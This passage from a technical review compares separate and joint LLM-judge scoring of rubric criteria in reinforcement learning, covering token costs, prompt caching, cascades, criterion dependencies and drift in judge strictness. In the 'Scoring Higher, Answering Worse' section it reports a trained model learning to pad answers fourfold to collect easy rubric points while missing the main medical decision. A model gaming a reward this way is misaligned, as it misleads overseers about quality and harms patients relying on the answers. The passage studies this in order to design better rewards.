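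In Zhang and colleagues' repeat test, separate verdicts were more repeatable than joint ones in seven of eight settings, which suggests that the extra spread under separate scoring isn't mainly random variation between calls. Some of the spread could still come from stable biases, which repeat as reliably as correct verdicts.

Researchers could tell these apart by storing complete response groups and scoring each one twice in each mode. Within a group, the covariance between the two runs' rewards, divided by their variance, gives the repeatable share of the spread. They would then compare each group's rewards with rewards calculated from trusted labels. A preference for long answers would raise the repeatable share without improving agreement with the trusted labels. Since both modes would score the same responses, this test would also avoid the main weakness of the tie statistics, which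 come from models that had already begun to diverge.

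## How much more does separate scoring cost, and what brings the cost down?

Providers of language models charge by the token. They have one price for input, the tokens a model reads, and a higher price for output, the tokens it writes, including reasoning that the user may never see. For a rubric of K criteria, the two modes use:

| Mode | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | K × (instructions + response + one criterion) | K × output per criterion |
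| Joint | instructions + response + K × one criterion | K × output per criterion |

With K criteria, scoring each one separately means you pay for the instructions and the response (which here includes the conversation that led to it) K times instead of once. The criteria cost the same in both modes, and so does the output, as long as the judge writes the same amount about each criterion in both.

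### A rubric with ten criteria

Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens, the conversation and response 1,000, and each criterion 50. The judge writes 400 tokens per criterion, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it does for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Measured in input tokens, the costs are:

separate: 10 × 1,550 + 5 × 4,000 = 35,500

joint: 2,000 + 5 × 4,000 = 22,000

Scoring each criterion separately takes ten times as many calls as scoring them jointly, but costs 1.61 times as much. It needs nearly eight times the input, but output accounts for 91% of the cost of joint scoring, and the output cost does not grow when the criteria are scored separately.

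The ratio is higher if the judge writes very little. The judge that Yazdani and colleagues used answers with a single word or phrase and no explanation, which takes six output tokens. At six tokens per criterion, separate scoring in the example costs 15,800 and joint scoring costs 2,300, a ratio of 6.9. The ratio approaches ten only when the response is long and both the criteria and the verdicts are short.

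### What three judges cost

Rao and Callison-Burch recorded tokens and costs for all 5,003 verdicts in both modes. Token counts are in millions.

| Judge and mode | Calls | Input | Output | Reasoning (part of output) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, separate | 5,003 | 12.06 | 0.87 | 0.50 | $1.84 |
| Luna, joint | 1,021 | 3.88 | 0.57 | 0.25 | $1.01 |
| Gemini, separate | 5,003 | 10.97 | 3.30 | 2.98 | $20.59 |
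| Gemini, joint | 1,021 | 3.70 | 2.33 | 1.96 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek, separate | 5,003 | 11.24 | 4.25 | 3.95 | $4.18 |
| DeepSeek, joint | 1,021 | 3.67 | 2.94 | 2.60 | $3.40 |

Separate scoring made 4.9 times as many calls as joint scoring and cost 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low, because OpenRouter charged 1.34 times DeepSeek's list price for the separate run and 1.70 times for the joint run. At list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

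These runs differ from the simple formula in two ways. Joint prompts had longer instructions, so input only tripled under separate scoring. The judges also reasoned more about each criterion when they scored it alone. Gemini received no caching discount, so its bill shows how much input and output each added. Its separate run cost $9.07 more than its joint run, with $5.45 going to extra input and $3.61 to extra output. If Gemini had written no more in the separate run than in the joint run, separate scoring would have cost about 1.5 times as much as joint scoring.

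Longer rubrics raise the cost ratio, but much more slowly than they raise the number of calls. On HealthBench, with two criteria per text, scoring them separately with Gemini cost 1.33 times as much as scoring them together. On the FED-Dialogue panel, with ten criteria, it cost 2.47 times as much, the highest ratio for any judge on any panel.

Judges that don't have a hidden reasoning phase can also write more in separate calls. *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), a small experiment on answers to 32 questions, compared six separate calls with one joint call that covered the same six qualities. Separate calls raised the median input from 807 to 2,751 tokens and the median output from 518 to 1,270. At the example's prices, the six calls would cost about 2.7 times as much as the joint call. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it cannot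 show whether the longer explanations were worth paying for.

### Prompt caching depends on the order of the prompt

Much of the extra input in separate scoring is text that the provider has just processed. Prompt caching reduces the price of such text:

1. The provider processes the first call's prompt and stores the results of the computation.
2. When another call arrives, the provider compares its prompt with stored ones, token by token from the beginning.
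3. It reuses the stored results for the opening that matches and charges less for those tokens. Luna's price falls from $0.20 to $0.02 per million.
4. From the first token that differs, it processes everything again at full price, even if the same text appears later in both prompts.

A language model's computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the stored results for a response can't be reused when a different criterion comes before the response.

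Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts had this problem. Each began with about 1,600 tokens of fixed instructions, followed by the criterion and then the text to be judged. In separate scoring, OpenAI reused 79.7% of Luna's input tokens, but almost all of these were instructions. It charged in full for the text on all but three of Luna's 5,003 calls, and slightly extra because it bills $0.25 per million tokens for storing new text.

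Caching only the instructions still lowered the relative cost of separate scoring. With Luna, separate scoring cost 1.82 times as much as joint scoring, and would have cost 2.36 times as much without any caching. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio was 1.56 and would have been 1.83 without caching.

Putting the response before the criterion would save more. The table recalculates the ten-criterion example with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price and the instructions already cached by earlier calls. The ratios compare separate with joint scoring under the same caching.

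| Arrangement | Input cost | Total, 400 output tokens per criterion | Total, 6 output tokens per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no caching | 2,000 | 22,000 | 2,300 |
| Separate, no caching | 15,500 | 35,500 (1.61×) | 15,800 (6.9×) |
| Joint, with caching | 1,550 | 21,550 | 1,850 |
| Separate, criterion first | 11,000 | 31,000 (1.44×) | 11,300 (6.1×) |
| Separate, response first | 2,900 | 22,900 (1.06×) | 3,200 (1.7×) |

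When the prompt puts the response before the criterion, separate scoring costs only 6% more than joint scoring for a judge that explains its verdicts. This order saves even more with a judge that answers in one word, because nearly all of its cost is for input. Yazdani and colleagues already put the response first, but they don't report how much of it their provider reused.

The saving also depends on timing. If all ten calls start at once, the provider has no stored results for the response yet and may charge full price for it in every call. The input cost then returns to 11,000. A program can avoid this by sending one call and waiting for the reply before sending the other nine, but this takes longer. *Autorubric*, the framework used for Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, launches a response's calls together, so reordering its prompts might not be enough to get the saving.

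A developer should also check that the new order does not change the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested only prompts with the criterion first.

### From one response to a training run

Suppose each training step uses 256 prompts with eight responses each, and each rubric has ten criteria. Separate scoring then needs 256 × 8 × 10 = 20,480 calls per step, and joint scoring needs 2,048.

The FED-Dialogue panel also has ten criteria per text, so its costs give a rough estimate. At those rates, a step with Gemini would cost about $68 in separate scoring and $27 in joint scoring. A step with Luna would cost about $5.30 in separate scoring and $2.40 in joint scoring. Over 300 steps, Gemini would cost about $20,000 in separate scoring and $8,000 in joint scoring, while Luna would cost about $1,600 in separate scoring. Choosing a cheaper judge can therefore save far more than combining the calls,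 if the cheaper judge is accurate enough. Longer responses would raise all these figures.

Yazdani and colleagues measured separate scoring during real training. Each step had only 256 responses, but the medical rubrics had about 30 criteria per response, so separate scoring took 7,716 calls and 11.1 million input tokens per step. Joint scoring should save the most when the judge writes almost nothing, as theirs did. If each criterion takes about 40 tokens, 256 joint calls would need roughly 0.7 million input tokens, about a seventeenth of what separate scoring used.

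### Waiting, rate limits and failed calls

Separate scoring can be faster for a single response because the calls can run in parallel. A joint judge writes its tokens one after another, so it has to finish one verdict before it starts the next. In the experiment with six qualities, separate calls cut the median wait by about 38%.

This advantage disappears in training if there are already enough calls to use the judge's full capacity. Splitting each joint call into ten then only lengthens the queue. In Yazdani and colleagues' medical runs with the standard reward, judging took a median of 1,451 seconds of a 2,274-second step, about three times as long as generating the responses. They ran eight judge calls at a time. If all eight slots were always in use, each call took only about 1.5 seconds, so the number of calls caused most of the delay.

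More slots would help until the program reached the provider's rate limit. Perplexity, for example, allows ten requests per second to its Decider model. At that rate, 20,480 calls take 34 minutes and 2,048 take under three and a half minutes. Yazdani and colleagues also ran into limits during one medical step, when their provider blocked 739 attempts. Sending requests to other endpoints increased the number of attempts by 11%.

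With joint calls, however, a few replies can take very long. On FED-Dialogue, a tenth of DeepSeek's joint calls took more than 160 seconds. A training step cannot finish until the last reward arrives, so one slow reply can delay the whole step.

When a joint call fails, all the verdicts for that response are lost. Separate calls can leave more responses missing a verdict, but each missing verdict takes only one short call to fill in. DeepSeek's joint calls failed on 0.5% of texts. Its separate calls failed 0.18% of the time, and at that rate about 1.8% of responses scored on a ten-criterion rubric would lack at least one verdict.

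The program must not count a failed judge call as a verdict. *Autorubric* recorded three of DeepSeek's failed calls on binary criteria as "not met". In training, such an error would lower a response's reward for a reason unrelated to its quality.

### Small batches

Scoring a few criteria per call removes much of the repeated input. In the ten-criterion example without caching, batches of up to four need three calls and 5,000 input tokens, compared with 15,500 for separate scoring and 2,000 for joint scoring. This removes 78% of the input that separate scoring adds over joint scoring. With 400 output tokens per criterion, the total is 25,000, or 14% more than joint scoring.

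Lv and colleagues used batches of this size in training. With 896 responses per step, they needed roughly 2,700 calls instead of 10,300. They ran an 8-billion-parameter judge on one of their eight machines, with up to 32 requests at a time, and instructed it to leave out explanations. Without explanations, most of the tokens are input, so batching probably saved a large share of the computation.

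Scoring criteria in batches restores little of the isolation that separate calls provide, as the interference experiments showed for the largest judge on HealthBench. A developer who accepts batches of four may therefore have little reason to avoid scoring the full list in one call.

### Judging only the most informative criteria

Another way to save is to leave some criteria unjudged. Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from adaptive exams, which choose each question according to the answers so far. A small neural network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty and its discrimination (how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones). The method then works as follows for each response group:

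1. Start with the same estimate of quality for every response.
2. Calculate how much a verdict on each unjudged criterion would reveal about the quality of the responses.
3. Judge the most informative criterion for all eight responses.
4. Update the quality estimates, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The estimated quality serves as the reward in place of the weighted sum. For a response of quality z, the information from a criterion with difficulty b and discrimination a is

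information = a² × φ(u)² ÷ [P × (1 − P)], where u = a × (z − b)

Here P is the predicted chance that the response meets the criterion, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at u. For a given discrimination, a criterion is most informative when P is 50% and about a third as informative when P is 95%.

Models trained this way with half the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of models trained with the standard reward and every criterion judged. The standard models met 73.4% of criteria on average across four datasets. Judging half the criteria reduced judge calls by 49% and shortened the median medical step from 2,336 to 1,787 seconds.

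Judging fewer criteria still lowered the score, which the comparison with the standard reward does not show. Rubric Response Theory reached 74.6% with full judging, 74.3% when 80% of the criteria were judged, and about 1.2 points less than full judging when half were. Halving the criteria at random lowered the standard method's score more, by 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

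The method can also miss rare but serious errors. If nearly all responses avoid an error, the criterion for it carries little information, and the method may leave it unjudged. In the infection rubric, the rare response that advises stopping the drug early might not be penalized. A developer could require the judge to check such criteria every time.

Choosing criteria one at a time works well with prompt caching, because each call that scores a response starts after the previous one has finished and can reuse the cached text. Choosing criteria this way saves much less in joint scoring, where dropping a criterion removes its text and verdict but not the instructions or the response.

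### Judges that write no text

The cheap classifiers in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free.

Jev's verdicts on all nine panels cost $0.063. Luna cost 29 times as much in separate scoring and 16 times as much in joint scoring, while Gemini cost 325 times as much in separate scoring and 182 times as much in joint scoring. In 27 comparisons with the three language models in separate scoring, Jev was clearly more accurate in four and clearly less accurate in four. Three of the four comparisons where it was more accurate were on the two binary panels, and all four where it was less accurate were on panels with scales. The Decider costs less than half as much per token as Jev. It was clearly more accurate in eight comparisons and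 clearly less accurate in five, though its training data include labels from HelpSteer2, the source of one of the panels.

These models don't output reasons, so a developer cannot check why a response failed. They also receive all the criteria together, so a developer who chooses them for their low price loses the guarantee that each criterion is scored in isolation. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether one question in a request affects the answers to the others.

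*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) describes an open classifier that scores one criterion at a time. It turns the response and criterion into one vector and each level's description into another, then picks the level whose vector is most similar. Since the level vectors don't depend on the response, the program can compute them once and reuse them. As the descriptions on a five-level scale grew from 10 to 3,000 tokens each, the classifier stayed at about 28 milliseconds per verdict, while a text-reading judge built on the same base model slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds.

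Training rubrics would gain much less from this. Their criteria usually have only short "met" and "not met" levels, and at 10 tokens per level the difference was four milliseconds. *RubriX* still rereads the whole response for every criterion. In its developers' own tests, it was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than Jev on HealthBench and 14.1 points less accurate on a legal checklist.

### A cheap judge first

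A cascade uses a cheap judge for every criterion and sends only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from their recorded verdicts, with Jev as the first judge. They set the confidence threshold on half the texts and tested it on the other half. The table shows the cost of matching the accuracy of the best language model on each panel, as a percentage of the cost of using that model for every verdict.

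| Panel | Criteria per text | Separate calls to the second judge | Joint calls to the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 6.8 | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| HealthBench | 2.0 | 15.6% | 28.3% |
| ELLIPSE | 6.0 | 99.8% | 100.4% |
| FED-Turn | 8.0 | 45.5% | 99.1% |
| FED-Dialogue | 10.0 | 77.9% | 93.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 4.0 | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| LFQA | 3.0 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| USR-TC | 5.0 | 47.5% | 73.0% |
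| USR-PC | 5.0 | 31.3% | 44.6% |

The cascade cost less than half as much on seven of the nine panels with separate calls, but on only four with joint calls. This is mainly because, with joint calls, a single uncertain criterion triggers a call that covers the whole rubric. On USR-TC, Jev passed on 38.1% of the verdicts, but these came from 81.9% of the texts. If a cheap judge is uncertain about each criterion 10% of the time, independently of the others, 65% of responses to a ten-criterion rubric will have at least one uncertain criterion. Part of the difference between separate and joint calls also comes from changes in the second judge's accuracy, which set the target.

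Cascades saved money but barely improved accuracy. When the second judge used separate calls, the average gain over the best single judge was at most 1.5 points. Cascades keep the first judge's confident errors, and the language models would have made most of the same errors.

In training, a cascade could also send the same criterion to different judges for different responses in a group, which adds noise to the rewards. To avoid this, the program can send a criterion to the expensive judge for every response in the group if the cheap judge is unsure about it for any of them, but this reduces the saving.

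## Which criteria need the rest of the rubric?

Separate scoring works best when every criterion makes sense by itself. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, requires that the score on one rubric item not depend on another. Many rubrics don't meet this condition. Lv and colleagues had a language model look for dependencies between criteria in 5,000 HealthBench rubrics. It found at least one in 91.8% of the rubrics, and an average of 10.9 dependencies among 11.5 criteria. Two people checked 180 dependencies from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and accepted 91.7% of them, but they did not look for dependencies the model had missed.

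### How one criterion can depend on another

Some criteria refer to others in the rubric. For example, "Contains any other factual error" means any error that the rubric doesn't already list. A judge given only this criterion can't identify which errors those are, so it may penalise a mistake that another criterion already covers.

Some criteria depend on others. For example, the criterion "Explains why the diagnosis given is right" assumes that the diagnosis is right. If the correct diagnosis appears only in another criterion, a judge scoring this one alone has to rely on its own medical knowledge to check it.

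Criteria can also overlap. Suppose the rubric for a research summary includes "supports every claim with a source" and "makes no unsupported claims", each with a weight of 3. A summary with one uncited claim then loses six points. A judge given both criteria could deduct points for the fault only once, but it would probably need an instruction to do so.

Graded scales can also depend on the other scales in the rubric. ELLIPSE, the set of English learners' essays, has six five-level scales. The grammar levels differ only in the number of errors: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" and "few or no". A judge that sees only this scale may count spelling mistakes and awkward phrases as grammar errors, although they belong under the conventions and phraseology scales. The cohesion scale is easier to apply alone because it names features to look for, such as transitional words.

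Criteria about coherence or consistency can be scored without the rest of the rubric. They need the whole response, which every separate call includes. Showing the judge only excerpts of the response is a different practice, and it would make these judgments worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubric rewards, describes an answer in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A judge that saw only that passage could not tell how late the advice came.

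### A wrong diagnosis, well explained

Consider a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, whose correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The rubric has three criteria:

- diagnoses a pulmonary embolism (weight 5)
- explains how the symptoms support the diagnosis given (weight 3)
- tells the patient to seek emergency care (weight 2)

Response A wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, explains clearly how the symptoms fit and sends the patient to hospital. A judge that scores only the explanation criterion has good reason to answer "met", because that criterion applies to whatever diagnosis the response gives. The reward is then (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the explanation counts only when the diagnosis is right, the reward is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

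Response B only names the embolism, so it gets 0.5 under either rule. If the explanation is scored on its own, A and B tie, and training doesn't favor the correct diagnosis. If credit for the explanation depends on a correct diagnosis, B leads by 0.3.

Lv and colleagues call this problem false credit propagation: a criterion adds a reward or a penalty although the condition that justifies it does not hold. It can occur even if every verdict is reasonable in itself. Their method, GEAR, leaves the verdicts alone and changes the formula:

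1. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric, but no responses, and marks which criteria depend on which.
2. Each link gets a retention factor, the share of credit that a criterion keeps when its condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for an activation link, where the condition decides whether the criterion applies at all.
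3. During training, the judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the criterion is met.
4. A program multiplies that score by c + (1 − c) × retention factor, where c is the probability that the condition holds. A criterion with several conditions gets one such multiplier for each.
5. The adjusted scores go into the usual weighted sum.

When the prerequisite is strong and the verdicts are certain, A's explanation keeps 20% of its credit, and A's reward is (0.6 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.26.

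Lv and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores over HealthBench, a writing benchmark and a legal one.

| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if the condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The all-or-nothing rule did worse than ignoring dependencies, perhaps because one wrong verdict on a condition also cancels the credit for everything that depends on it. The dependency links also have to be correct, since rewiring them at random gave Qwen a HealthBench score of 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 it reached with the plain sum.

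GEAR also removed 96.5% of the credit and penalties that the plain sum counted despite a failed condition. This figure is limited evidence about cases like the wrong diagnosis, because under GEAR's formula an explanation always keeps 20% of its credit when one strong prerequisite fails, and 60% when one weak prerequisite fails. The reduction could reach 96.5% only if most of the false credit came from activation links or from criteria with several failed conditions.

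*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a harsher formula that sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion fails. If the diagnosis is essential, response A gets zero reward even though it sends the patient to hospital.

### What a formula cannot repair

A formula has only the verdicts to work with. It can discount a verdict that is correct in itself, such as the one on A's explanation, but it can't supply information the judge lacked. If a judge reports that a response "contains any other factual error", the verdict doesn't show which error the judge found. A program could limit the combined penalty for overlapping criteria, but two "not met" verdicts don't show whether they have the same cause. GEAR doesn't try to limit that penalty, and its instructions rule out links between criteria that merely share a topic.

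A formula can't correct a false verdict either. *MetaRubric* tested how often judges credit missing content by having GPT-5.5 delete everything a criterion required from 1,000 responses that had earned credit on it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. If a judge accepts a diagnosis that the response never makes, GEAR treats the condition as satisfied and the explanation keeps its full credit.

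Only the judge can fix these cases, and it may need more of the rubric to do so. It is less clear whether the extra context helps in practice.

### Luna's essay scores, trait by trait

Seeing the rest of the rubric is most likely to have helped on the ELLIPSE panel, where joint scoring raised Luna's overall accuracy by 5.9 points. Rao and Callison-Burch also report results for individual traits. In the table, the offset is how far Luna's separate scores fell below the human labels on average.

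| Trait | Offset, separate (levels) | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | Change (points) | Change expected from a general rise in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | −1.14 | 13.2% | 30.6% | +17.4 | about +11 |
| Vocabulary | −1.19 | 12.0% | 26.0% | +14.0 | about +10 |
| Phraseology | −1.40 | 7.8% | 19.4% | +11.6 | about +8 |
| Cohesion | −0.52 | 44.6% | 32.6% | −12.0 | about +2 |

The overall gain implies that the other two traits, grammar and conventions, rose by only about two points each on average.

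Having all six scales together may have helped Luna assign each fault to the right one and stop lowering the syntax score for spelling mistakes. This would explain the three large gains but not the loss on cohesion.

The other explanation is that Luna became less strict. Joint scoring raised its average essay score by 0.23 levels. The last column of the table shows the estimated result if a random 23% of Luna's separate scores rose by one level and nothing else changed. This estimate assumes that no score was more than two levels too low and that every cohesion error was one level. A random rise like this would produce most of the gain on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology without any better reading of the essays.

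A general rise in scores does not explain the 12-point loss on cohesion either. Most of Luna's cohesion errors were probably scores that were too low, so a general rise should have corrected about as many scores as it spoiled. The loss is easier to explain if the cohesion scores fell. Luna scored cohesion less harshly than the other traits, so joint scoring may have pulled the trait scores towards one another, as a halo effect would, while also raising their average. The average joint score for cohesion would show whether this happened.

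The results from the other judges are inconclusive. DeepSeek became slightly stricter in joint scoring (its offset went from −1.16 to −1.22), and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini's scores rose by only 0.10 levels, but its accuracy rose by 6.1 points, nearly twice what the same calculation predicts, so context may have helped it.

Exact accuracy is a poor guide here because raising all of Luna's separate scores by one level would increase their accuracy to 46.8%, more than double that of joint scoring. A better test would compare how well each mode ranks the essays on each trait, since a general rise in scores barely affects the ranking.

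### Grouping criteria that belong together

A developer can put dependent criteria in one call and score the rest separately. These groups would keep a diagnosis and its explanation together, whereas batches formed by position in the list could split them. However, grouping all linked criteria could put the whole rubric back in one call. Connecting 11.5 criteria into a single group takes as few as 10.5 links, and HealthBench rubrics average 10.9 links. It would be safer to group only criteria with strong prerequisites or activation links.

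The closest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which divides each rubric into two to five groups. The judge returns one verdict per group, and a group counts only if all of its criteria hold. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and had another model grade its answers on physician-written criteria that were not used in training:

| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
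|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Separate verdicts, weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 |
| Grouped criteria, rewritten | 36.8 |
| Single overall score | 36.7 |

Training with separate verdicts taught the model to write answers four times as long, which earned enough easy points to make up for missing the main decision. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The rewritten groups also had a failure clause that cancelled the group's credit for errors such as delaying urgent care. All the trained models in the table still scored below the untrained one.

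These results support grouping the criteria, but not necessarily judging them together, because the grouped versions change both the judge's input and how the verdicts are turned into a reward. A program could apply the same all-must-hold rule to separate verdicts, and comparing the two approaches would show how much the shared call contributes. Strictness within a group seems to matter little, since a version that gave partial credit on four levels scored 36.3.

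Larger groups of criteria also reduce the training signal. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, the score was 36.9, but in about two thirds of the response groups every response got the same reward, so those groups produced no signal.

### Showing the whole rubric but asking for one verdict

Another option is to include every criterion in the prompt and ask about only one:

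```
[conversation and full response]

For reference, the full rubric has three criteria: the response (1) diagnoses a pulmonary embolism, (2) explains how the symptoms support the diagnosis given, and (3) tells the patient to seek emergency care.

Judge criterion 2 only. Answer true or false.
```

The judge can now see the correct diagnosis and which errors other criteria cover, but it has no earlier verdicts of its own to anchor this one. That may avoid much of the interference, since the joint judge in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* gave little attention to the wording of the other criteria.

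No published study appears to have tested this arrangement. The prompt would also have to state how the other criteria should affect the verdict, because criterion 2 here still refers to "the diagnosis given", and a judge could correctly answer "true" even after seeing that the diagnosis is wrong. In the ten-criterion cost example, showing the full rubric in every call would raise the input from 15,500 to 20,000 tokens before caching. Showing only the criterion that the current one depends on would add less text and less chance of interference.

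### Rewriting criteria to stand alone

Rewriting these criteria lets the judge score each one without seeing the rest of the rubric. "Explains how the symptoms support the diagnosis given" becomes "diagnoses a pulmonary embolism and explains how the symptoms support it". "Contains any other factual error" becomes "contains a factual error other than a wrong drug or dose". Response A now fails the explanation criterion even when that criterion is scored in its own call, and its reward falls to 0.2.

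A response with the wrong diagnosis then loses eight points instead of five. This has the same effect on the score as counting one fault twice, so the rubric's author has to decide whether they intend the extra loss.

The judge's instructions must also let it apply the new condition. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the judge not to fail a criterion merely because another part of the task is weak or missing. Under the original wording, this instruction keeps the judge from failing A's explanation because of its diagnosis. The new wording makes the correct diagnosis part of the criterion, so the judge should answer "not met".

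Lv and colleagues tested this approach by writing each condition into the criterion that depends on it and keeping the plain weighted sum. Averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, a little over half the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3. Their judge received up to four criteria per call, so a criterion with the original wording may sometimes have shared a call with its condition. Rewriting could therefore help more when every call contains one criterion.

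Seeing the rest of the rubric may help less when criteria already describe substantial steps. On science questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that rewriting criteria one by one recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss from training, while grouping and rewriting them together recovered 7.5.

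## Does the judge's standard shift from one call to the next?

Two calls to the same judge can differ in strictness, just as two graders following the same rubric can. The effect on the reward depends on whether the standard shifts between the criteria of one response, between responses on the same criterion, or over time.

### What each shift does to the reward

A shift in the judge's standard between criteria acts like a change in their weights. Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 4. On the first, the judge accepts 95% of the responses that meet it and rejects 85% of those that don't. On the second, it requires more evidence, so it accepts only 55% and rejects 95%. Adding each pair of rates and subtracting 1, as in the formula for the expected reward difference, gives 0.80 and 0.50. The second criterion therefore separates responses only as much as a criterion with a weight of 4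 × 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 2.5 would under the first standard. This distorts the rubric, but in the same way for every response in the group.

If the judge's standard shifts between responses, their ranking can reverse. In the infection rubric, naming the right drug has weight 5, and giving the dose and duration has weight 3. Responses A and B name the same correct drug and dose, but A adds "for about a week" and B gives no duration.

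| What the judge requires for "dose and duration" | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of days, for both | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Rough duration, for both | 1 | 5/8 |
| Dose alone, for both | 1 | 1 |
| Exact number of days for A, dose alone for B | 5/8 | 1 |

If the judge applies the same standard to both responses, A scores at least as high as B. If the standard differs between the two calls, B can score higher, and training then makes the model more likely to omit the duration.

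A shift over time does less harm within a response group, because the judge usually scores the whole group within minutes and an equal change in every reward cancels out. It matters more when comparing scores from different weeks, for example to track a model's progress.

### Does joint scoring hold one standard?

A judge that scores each criterion in a separate call can be stricter on some criteria than on others. Luna's ELLIPSE scores, for example, were far harsher on phraseology than on cohesion. A judge that sees all the criteria together might treat them more evenly, although Xu and colleagues found that its scores also depend on a criterion's position in the list.

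Training compares responses, however, and joint scoring uses a new call for each response, just as separate scoring does. So joint scoring cannot rule out a shift in the judge's standard between responses, which can change their ranking within a group.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured how often joint scoring changes the order of responses. Their judge reads a proposed code change, or patch, and about ten criteria, and returns a binary verdict on each criterion. For each of 100 programming tasks, they chose the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring patches and added the reference solution. The judge scored all 400 patches five times against fixed rubrics.

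The judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 95.2% of criteria, but it ranked the patches in exactly the same order on only 63 of the 100 tasks. Most of the reordering was slight, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between runs. These patches covered a wide range of scores, though. Responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often closer in quality, so their order may change more. More reasoning did not help. At a medium reasoning setting, the judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 93.1% of criteria and kept the order on 57 tasks.

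Gerek and colleagues did not test separate scoring, so their results don't show which mode reorders responses more. There is reason to expect that joint scoring does, because if a joint call starts lenient and stays lenient, several verdicts on that response rise together. Across ten separate calls, chance differences in strictness would partly cancel out. This fits the repeat test by Zhang and colleagues, in which separate verdicts were usually more repeatable.

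The effect of an unstable verdict also depends on the formula that combines verdicts into a grade. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded 52 papers by AI agents, four times per paper. Opus 5.5 rated 94.9% of the main rubric's items the same in all four runs, compared with 89.7% for Astra. But it gave the same overall grade to only 57.7% of papers, compared with 86.5% for Astra. A paper passes each stage only if every relevant item passes, so one changed rating can change the grade, whereas it would change a weighted sum by only that item's weight.

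A judge's total scores can be consistent between runs even when its scores on one criterion are not. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 students' handwritten exams twice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, reliability was 0.96 for the total but 0.52 for a drawing question, where only five of the 15 marks matched exactly. With so few students, the estimate for the drawing question is imprecise, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.80.

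### Strictness across models and versions

Sunkavalli's pre-registered essay audit has the most detailed figures on strictness. On the 1,000-point scale for the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 above, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation does not reveal such a gap.

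On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the difference, but the standard deviation among the judges was still 8 to 15 times that between the humans.

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

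| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. Agreement with humans changed in at least four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that strictness would change and agreement would not. He used every model through Amazon's hosting platform, so he cannot separate changes in the models from changes in how Amazon ran them.

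The judges were fairly consistent from one call to the next. Nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from the sampling temperature of 0.7. But the best judge had a smaller error than a second human rater on only one of the four English sets.

Strictness also depended on essay quality. On two English sets, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. A third set showed no such pattern, and a fourth showed the reverse. A judge that is harsher on better work narrows the score differences within a response group, and repeating its calls would not reveal the problem.

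Switching to another company's model has similar effects. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, had three judges score the same responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judge also depended on the model whose responses were scored, ranging from 5.2 points for GPT-OSS 120B to 8.7 for Claude Opus 4.6.

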